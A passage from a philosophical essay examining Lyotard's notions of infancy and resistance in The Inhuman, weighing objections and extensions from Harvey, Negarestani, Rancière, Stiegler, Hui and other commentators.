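Lyotard gave a more exact account in "La Phrase-affect", a late essay collected after his death in *Misère de la philosophie*. In *The Differend* he had argued that a phrase normally involves four things: a meaning, something the phrase is about, someone who addresses it and someone who receives it. All four are present when a patient tells a dentist "my tooth hurts". In the passages that Harvey quotes, an affect-phrase has only a meaning, which can only be pleasure, pain or both. It is about nothing, comes from no "I" and goes to no "you". A newborn's cry is the obvious example. Parents respond as though the baby had called them, but on Lyotard's view the baby has not yet distinguished itself from them.

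Lyotard bases this on Aristotle's distinction between voice, which animals also use to signal pleasure and pain, and articulate speech, which lets people discuss what is just. He calls the time before speech *infantia*, but the voice remains after speech arrives. If someone says "I'm fine" in a flat tone, a friend may still hear the distress. Bell reports that in the essay on Freud, Lyotard says the inarticulate voice gives the articulate one its timbre. Lyotard also says that writing has "a debt of affect" which it can never pay off. A poem about grief can never quite repeat the grief, because it adds a speaker, an object and a reader that the grief did not have before.

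This is a better case for the remainder than the argument from education, because readers can notice it in their own conversations. But Lyotard also cites Aristotle's remark that animals signal their feelings to one another, which seems to imply that these signals have recipients. He could reply that a feeling can spread without being addressed to anyone, as a yawn does.

### Harvey's objections

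Harvey calls "childhood" a fallacious translation of *enfance* and gives examples of the harm it has done. One English introduction to Lyotard discusses the inhuman at length without connecting it to *enfance*, and the short book *Lyotard and the Inhuman* leaves the term out of its list of key ideas. Harvey offers himself as an example of an adult *infans*. When he wrote the article, he was living in Berlin and could read German philosophy reasonably well but spoke German miserably.

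"Infancy" preserves the link with *infans*, and it suits the child on page 4 who can't yet stand or talk. But English readers will also take it for an age of life, and a shorter one than childhood. "Childhood" fits the argument from education, which is about real children who need schooling. Much of the confusion therefore comes from Lyotard, who starts with an age of life and ends with something that isn't one. Lauret similarly complains that Lyotard's idea of childhood becomes so abstract that it no longer helps anyone think about the distress and promise of actual children.

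The first of Harvey's two objections to the theory itself is that Lyotard neglects gesture. Lyotard noticed that gestures, like cries, express feeling, but then concentrated on the voice. Harvey observes that Lyotard wrote about music and painting but not dance. He cites the philosopher Maxine Sheets-Johnstone, who argues that infants think in movement and begin to form a theory of objects at two or three months old. This is a serious objection. If a baby reaching for a rattle is already directed towards something, much of life before speech doesn't fit Lyotard's description of a feeling that is about nothing. Lyotard could restrict the affect-phrase to pure pleasure and pain, but then it would describe only part of infancy.

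Harvey's second objection concerns Emma Eckstein, a patient of Freud's whom Lyotard used as his main example. A shopkeeper assaulted her when she was eight. According to Freud, the memory began to disturb her only after puberty, when a harmless scene in another shop brought it back. Lyotard was interested in this delay because the event seemed to have left a mark before she could feel its meaning. But Harvey points out that an eight-year-old can talk, so Emma had left *infantia* years earlier. Lyotard had already conceded that what she knew at eight counted against him, but he answered that this was not essential to his idea, which was philosophical and not psychoanalytic.

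Harvey finds the answer weak, but his objection is hard to reconcile with his complaint about the translation. If *enfance* isn't an age, Emma can't have been too old for it. She had language but perhaps no words for what had happened to her, much as Harvey lacked words in Berlin. Lyotard can say this only if *infantia* means being speechless about something in particular, which is inconsistent with his definition of it in "La Phrase-affect" as the time before speech.

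### Negarestani's public inhuman

One objection is that nobody can examine or share a secret inhuman. The philosopher Reza Negarestani also places the inhuman inside human beings, but he wants it to be public. In *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part I* (2014), he calls inhumanism "a vector of revision". He thinks that to be human is to give and answer reasons, and that people who commit themselves to this must accept consequences they didn't foresee. For example, someone who believes humans deserve respect because they can reason would have to respect a reasoning being of another species or change their view. Enough revisions of this kind could leave very little of the original picture of "man".

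Negarestani (2025), in *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy*, also contrasts "two inhumans", his own and that of Nick Land, a philosopher who treats accelerating technology and capitalism as a verdict that no human argument can overturn. Negarestani does not mention Lyotard there or in *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part II* (2014). *Une finitude inhumaine / An Inhuman Finitude* makes the comparison, saying that Lyotard and Negarestani both oppose an external, oppressive inhuman to an inner and secret one. "Secret" is wrong for Negarestani, who demands that whatever exceeds people become "shareable, testable, revisable".

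His arguments still apply to Lyotard. In Part II he attacks "ineffabilism", the belief that thought has something special that nobody could ever construct. In the essay on Land he warns that people who put a source of authority beyond criticism can use it to justify anything. The first charge fits Lyotard fairly well, the second less well, because infancy as he describes it provides no verdicts. But a writer could still claim to be faithful to infancy and dismiss every critic as insensitive to it, and Lyotard offers no way to tell when such a claim is false.

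Negarestani agrees that there is always "a remainder that forces revision", since no account of reality is complete. For him the remainder is material for a better account. Lyotard would be suspicious of this, because development also turns whatever disturbs it into a means of improvement. Negarestani can fairly reply that a system can adapt without ever having to justify itself, whereas people who revise their beliefs owe each other reasons. This reply is harder to apply to babies, who can't yet give reasons. He would need some other basis for what adults owe them, while Lyotard starts from their case.

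Lyotard's best reply to the charge that nobody can examine the inner inhuman is that he argues for it from things anyone can observe, such as adults' trouble with institutions and their need for art. He does, but people can observe the same things and prefer a rival explanation. He has a stronger reply on whether the inner inhuman can be shared. In "Gloss on Resistance", he writes about Winston's diary in George Orwell's *1984* and says, in a passage Locke quotes, that such writing may not pass on any knowledge of an experience but still offers "a sharing of a sensibility". Readers don't need the facts of Winston's childhood, because they have all had a childhood themselves. They can recognise something in the diary without being able to state it, but if two readers disagree about what they have recognised, Lyotard gives them no way to settle it.

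## Resistance when no alternative is left

On the last page of the introduction (p. 7), Lyotard asks what people can still do about the system. He answers with two rhetorical questions, and the argument behind them has four steps:

1. Development takes away the hope of an alternative to the system, in theory and in practice.
2. The politics that people inherited from revolutionary movements therefore has no more use.
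3. Resistance to the system's inhumanity is all that remains of politics.
4. The debt to the indetermination from which each person was born is all that anyone has left to resist with.

Revolutionaries want to replace one system with another, so their politics loses its use if no replacement is possible. But many kinds of politics fall between revolution and resistance. The nineteenth-century campaigners who got children out of factories didn't replace the system, but they did more than refuse to forget something. Lyotard would probably say that such reforms make the system run better, since children who go to school become more productive workers. That may be true, but the children were still better off.

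He also moves too quickly from resistance to the debt. Workers can strike, and residents can sue a company that pollutes their river. These are counterexamples unless "resistance" means something narrower than making the system behave differently, as it does in the rest of the book.

### The French wording

Harvey quotes the passage from a 2014 reprint of the French, where development takes away the hope of an "alternative décisive". The English translation has no "decisive". The adjective leaves room for smaller alternatives, such as a cooperative bank, that don't settle the fate of the whole system. This makes Lyotard's starting point easier to believe, but it weakens his conclusion, because people who have small alternatives can do more than resist.

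The English translation has two questions, one about what remains as "politics" and one about what is left to resist with. Harvey prints only the second. He may have skipped a line, which is easy to do when copying two sentences that begin with the same words, as these probably did in French. The difference matters because, without the first question, Lyotard never says that resistance is all there is to politics. The shorter version more easily supports Harvey's view that childhood opens onto a politics that is still possible.

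The English translation also has Lyotard say that it is enough not to forget the debt "in order to resist it", as though people should resist the debt. The French has only "pour résister" ("to resist"), with no object, which makes better sense.

### Anamnesis

Nobody knew their own infancy as a fact, so not forgetting it can't mean keeping a memory of it. Lyotard explains the alternative in the book's second chapter, "Rewriting Modernity", using a 1914 paper by Freud. Some patients repeat an old pattern without noticing. Others try to remember, and look for the original cause of their trouble as a detective looks for a culprit. Freud's third possibility is working through, in which patients say whatever comes to mind and the analyst listens, both without deciding beforehand what matters.

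Lyotard compares Marx to a detective who believed he had found the original crime of modern society, the exploitation of workers, and that exposing it would free humanity. In Lyotard's view, the revolutions that followed only renewed the harm. This gives him a reason, which he leaves out of the introduction, for giving up revolutionary politics. People who think they have found the single cause of their unhappiness build the next order around that diagnosis and overlook whatever it omits. This conclusion is sweeping for one based largely on the Soviet case, and it doesn't apply to reformers who never looked for a single cause.

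The fourth chapter, "Logos and Techne, or Telegraphy", connects anamnesis with technology. According to Bojesen's *Educational Resistance* (2021), Lyotard distinguishes three effects of recording on memory. "Breaching" forms habits, "scanning" retrieves and dates the past, and "passing" is another name for anamnesis. Breaching lets a pianist play a scale without thinking, and scanning lets her recall the year she learned it.

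Lyotard illustrates passing with an example from music on page 168. Conservatoires teach composers particular instruments, rhythms and scales. A composer who questions all of these finds vibrating air underneath, with its frequency, amplitude and duration. The composer then sees that the scales are not necessary, but can still use and enjoy them. Lyotard's cases include *Mureau* by John Cage and David Tudor, and Pierre Boulez's *Répons*.

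This makes anamnesis much less mysterious. But a physicist can break sound down into frequency and amplitude, and nobody would call that a return to infancy. The composer must also spend some time not knowing what will count as music. Whether this revives anything from childhood depends on Lyotard's argument from education.

Lyotard asks on page 54 whether anyone can recall what nobody recorded. He thinks people can try, if the event broke the surface that should have recorded it. He borrows an image from Dōgen, a thirteenth-century Zen philosopher, of a presence that a mirror can't reflect but that smashes the mirror. Someone who finds the broken glass knows that something happened. The image explains how infancy could leave a trace, but many things break mirrors, so it doesn't explain how anyone could recognise the trace as infancy's.

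### Bearing witness

Lyotard gives writing, thought and the arts the task of bearing witness to the debt. But an artist can't report on infancy the way a witness in court reports what they saw. Harvey quotes Lyotard's remark, in his late book on Augustine, that the infant doesn't testify but is itself testimony. On this view, an artist should focus less on describing the speechless condition than on putting other people in it for a moment.

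Hoshino's *The Sublime and Capitalism in Jean-François Lyotard* discusses Lyotard's main example, the American painter Barnett Newman, who made large fields of colour crossed by thin vertical bands. Lyotard thought these paintings tell no story. Before viewers interpret them, they are surprised that there is something there rather than nothing, and for that instant they are affected without having words for it. Hui (2019) describes Lyotard's idea of sensibility as primarily a form of "resistance" and contrasts it with Kant's. For Kant, sensibility supplies material that the mind then puts in order, while Lyotard values the moment when the mind fails to do so.

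This isn't a political programme, since Lyotard doesn't say which laws people should pass or who should own what. An economy could grow just as fast in a city full of painters like Newman. He doesn't promise success either. He writes that the arts "venture" to bear witness, and that not forgetting will "perhaps" keep people from being unjust. On page 57 he wonders whether technologies that reach deeper into the mind might also sharpen people's resistance, then drops the idea as a "vague hope".

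Lyotard is clearer about failure, which he identifies with Newspeak in a passage on Orwell that Bojesen quotes. Newspeak is the state of a language when nobody wants to say anything new in it any more. Keeping alive the desire to say something new is a coherent aim, though a much smaller one than most people expect of politics.

### A system that asks for criticism

In "The Wall, the Gulf, the System", an essay in *Postmodern Fables*, Lyotard rejects open criticism of the system as an alternative to resistance, even if resistance achieves little. Longo, in *The Inhuman, All Too Human*, quotes the essay's claim that emancipation is now "the charge of the system itself", which demands criticism so that it can do the job more efficiently. Suppose an auditor finds that a bank turns away women who would have repaid their loans. When the bank changes its rules, the women get their loans and the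 bank earns more, so the auditor's successful criticism also strengthens the system.

Lyotard had held a version of this view since the early 1970s. Hoshino recounts that Lyotard and a friend used to dream of a book with no title and no author. Lyotard came to think this was naive, because anonymity would make the book prestigious to own. He concluded that criticism strengthens capitalism and that people should instead divert the desires that sustain it.

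The argument shows that criticism can improve the system without replacing it, not that criticism is pointless, as the example of the women with the loans makes clear. It is also a problem for Lyotard's own proposal, because dealers can sell an act of witness as easily as publishers can sell a critique. In 2014 Christie's sold Newman's *Black Fire I* for $84 million. Lyotard could reply that a critic who names a fault shows what the system needs to repair, whereas infancy involves no demand that anyone could meet. Someone who buys a Newman doesn't own the surprise people feel in front of it. This reply does protect witness from being absorbed, but only by making it easy for the system to tolerate.

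Longo prefers what Lyotard called fabulation, the telling of stories such as his fable about the sun, to bring out possibilities that education has left dormant. Longo also thinks that the system has changed since the 1980s, when it could promise everyone self-realisation. In Longo's account, people now market themselves on digital platforms as brands that compete for attention and credit, and they denounce rivals to raise their own standing. This describes some online quarrels well, but not every complaint is self-promotion, as when an engineer reports a crack in a bridge.

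Longo hopes people will come to see themselves as meeting points in a network that nobody controls. In support, Longo cites Lyotard's 1984 notes for *Les Immatériaux*, which called man "a sort of synapse", and quantum field theory, in which particles are disturbances in fields. But the physics of particles doesn't settle whether people can govern themselves. By the time of *The Inhuman*, Lyotard also pictured the system as a network whose memory belongs to nobody. Anyone who looks to such a network for liberation risks repeating the mistake he admitted on page 2 of that book.

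### Artists and capitalists

Hoshino argues that avant-garde artists and capitalists have more in common than Lyotard's admirers usually notice. Once photography had made likenesses cheap, painters who carried on had to ask what painting was. Each new movement showed that painting could do without something earlier painters had treated as essential, such as depicting objects. Businesses also overturn established rules in search of something new. Lyotard saw the resemblance himself, and on page 105 he finds "something of the sublime" in the capitalist economy because it pursues infinite wealth or power, which nobody could ever experience. He also acknowledges a "kind of collusion" between capital and the avant-garde, since capitalism encourages artists to mistrust rules.

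In the same essay Lyotard distinguishes innovations from events. A company that launches a phone knows what result it wants and can count the sales, while an artist waits for something that has no settled meaning and may never come. One painting can be an investment to its owner and an event to a visitor, so the distinction, though real, doesn't divide artworks into two groups.

Chatonsky points out in *Le non-humain, l'inhumain et les ahumains* that Lyotard goes further in the last chapter of *The Inhuman*, writing that even the witness is a traitor. Chatonsky takes this to mean that art participates in development. It could also mean that artists betray infancy whenever they give it a form, even if they never sell the work.

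Hoshino returned to the subject in an essay for Technophany's *Lyotard and the 21st Century* (2025), a journal issue for the centenary of Lyotard's birth, published in August 2026. Hoshino finds the same ambivalence in the words "terror", "inhuman" and "immaterial", which Lyotard applies both to instruments of the capitalist system and to means of resisting it. Lyotard warned readers about "inhuman" but not about the other two, so readers have to work out which sense he means each time he uses them.

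### Ethics in place of politics

The philosopher Jacques Rancière accuses Lyotard of replacing politics with ethics. In *The sublime from Lyotard to Schiller*, he notes that for Kant the sublime is a feeling and not a kind of artwork. In Kant's account, people who fail to picture something overwhelming discover that their reason is free and superior to nature, and so pass from aesthetics into morality. Lyotard keeps the failure but has the mind discover a debt instead. Rancière calls this "radical servitude" to a law of the Other, which may be God's commandment or the power of the unconscious, in a passage that Walton (2012) reproduces. Önol (2022), in *Estetiğin Etik Dönüşü*, reports that Rancière places this "ethical turn" mainly after 1990, although Lyotard was already putting "politics" in quotation marks in 1988.

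"Servitude" is too strong a word for what the introduction describes, because the debt to infancy involves no orders. Rancière is right, however, that something is missing, since a debt that each soul owes separately doesn't help people who share a river decide who may draw water from it.

His own theory of politics, in *Disagreement* (1995), begins with a passage Lyotard also used, in which Aristotle separates voice from speech. Rancière's example is the revolt of the Roman plebeians. The patricians said that plebeians only made noise. The plebeians withdrew to the Aventine Hill and acted as people who could speak and make agreements, until the patricians had to negotiate. For Rancière, politics happens when people whom others treat as speechless prove them wrong. Lyotard is concerned with what stays speechless even in people to whom everyone listens. The two concerns are compatible, but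 only Rancière explains how anyone gets a hearing.

### Resist or invent

Bernard Stiegler, a French philosopher of technology, organised the 1986 conference at which Lyotard presented "Logos and Techne". Decades later he replied to Lyotard in an essay for *30 Years after Les Immatériaux*. Bojesen quotes him as saying that where Lyotard wants people to resist, they must "on the contrary, invent". Stiegler regarded technology as a *pharmakon*, a Greek word meaning both poison and remedy. He thought the devices that damage children's attention could also train it, and he wanted schools to work out how.

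Bojesen answers that resistance can itself be inventive and that Lyotard never opposed writing to technology. A composer engaged in anamnesis still uses instruments or computers, but without a rule that fixes the result. To demonstrate this, Bojesen made three recordings from a reading of one sentence by Lyotard. For breaching, software loops the sentence, and for scanning, it jumps around within the sentence. For passing, it cuts the sentence into grains so short that they sound like percussion, and fragments of the words return only near the end. Bojesen also distrusts Stiegler's confidence that schools should shape individuals to fit a collective.

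Bojesen is right about Lyotard's text, but Stiegler has the stronger argument about institutions. Someone will design the software that children use at school, and philosophers who won't discuss its design leave it to others. Lyotard asks on page 57 whether new technologies will allow anamnesis. If the answer depends on how engineers build them, people who want to keep resistance possible will have to help invent them.

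Two other contributors to the Technophany issue put anamnesis to new uses. Franziska Aigner argues against Stiegler that philosophers can't simply remember technology, because they never grasped it. Aigner thinks German memory culture, the public remembrance of the Nazi past, has to confront the same problem. Anna De Martino applies anamnesis to maps to rethink how people relate to the world. Both extend anamnesis beyond the solitary writer or painter, which partly answers the complaint that Lyotard's resistance is private.

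### Is there still no alternative?

*System Failure (?)* (2025), a University of Dundee article in the same issue, disputes the first step of Lyotard's argument using his own idea of a "sign of history". This idea, which Lyotard took from Kant, refers to an event that gives people some indication of where history is going. He counted the Budapest uprising of 1956 as one because workers who rose against a communist government refuted the doctrine that the party acted for them. The article argues that several events since then have revealed "massive fault-lines" in liberal democratic capitalism, so we can no longer believe that it has no alternative. But it finds that much of what Lyotard wrote about technology's growing influence on social and political life has proved correct. It hypothesizes that the system's failures might open ways to resist the dominance of technology.

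Such events can refute the belief that the liberal order is permanent. But the system in *The Inhuman* is wider than liberal democracy. An authoritarian government can also build computer networks and judge research by its efficiency. If such governments took over, people would have an alternative to the order Lyotard described in 1979, but development would continue. The article's argument is therefore stronger against *The Postmodern Condition* than against the introduction to *The Inhuman*.

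A shortage of energy or materials would be a more direct challenge. Krzykawski (2021) quotes Stiegler's last text, which credits Lyotard with foreseeing better than anyone how knowledge would turn into information, but says he never asked whether modernity could support itself or last. Longo expects ecological collapse long before the death of the sun. If they are right, development has a much nearer limit than Lyotard gave it. But running out of energy or materials wouldn't create a better system, so people would still need an alternative.

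### Yuk Hui's many systems

Yuk Hui devotes the last chapter of *Recursivity and Contingency* (2019) to Lyotard. In his interview with Lovink in *Cybernetics for the Twenty-First Century* (2019), he says he wants to develop Lyotard's inhuman into "a philosophy of fragmentation". He begins with a change in machines. An unexpected event can wreck a machine that works like a clock, but a machine-learning system can use it to improve. Hui calls such systems recursive, because they keep returning to themselves and each loop differs from the last. Lyotard had made a similar point about how development absorbs risks. So people can't resist the system just by surprising it.

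Hui therefore finds in Lyotard's inner inhuman something that no loop could absorb. In a passage quoted in *Lyotard's Brain and/or the Mathematical Universe*, he describes it as irreducible "to calculability, to statistics, and to preemptive algorithms". Erkan (2020), in *Yuk Hui's Axio-Cosmology of the Unknown*, stresses that Hui does not reject technology as a whole or Lyotard's critique of humanism. Hui compares the inhuman to the blank margins of Chinese and Japanese paintings, which complete what the painter has painted. Lyotard had used a similar image on page 56, where anamnesis offers "the white of the paper".

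Hui reasons that if every system leaves something out, none should become the only one. He wants many technical systems that draw on the different ways cultures understand technology. One test he mentions is whether the Chinese company Huawei, caught up in the conflict between the United States and China, would develop its own operating system or just another version of Android in Chinese. Huawei has since built HarmonyOS and removed the Android code from it, but people use it for much the same messaging, shopping and payments, so a separate system doesn't necessarily bring a different way of living with technology.

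Hui's reasoning also has a gap, because ten systems could all forget infancy as thoroughly as one. He needs to add that incompatible systems expose each other's omissions, and he comes close to this when he tells Lovink that new thought emerges from incompatibility between systems of thought. But Lyotard's principle of the third term suggests how the system might respond. Two incompatible payment networks create a demand for a service that converts between them, and then for rules to govern that service. Technical diversity could become one more source of complexity unless people also preserved some of the differences.

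Hui's resistance departs somewhat from Lyotard's. He shares Lyotard's belief that something in people escapes calculation, but he also has a programme, with a new syllabus, a movement that would transform industry as the Bauhaus hoped to, and a research network he founded in 2014. Lyotard thought that politics on this scale was no longer useful. The French wording does not entirely rule out Hui's programme, though, because a world of many partial alternatives might never need a decisive one.
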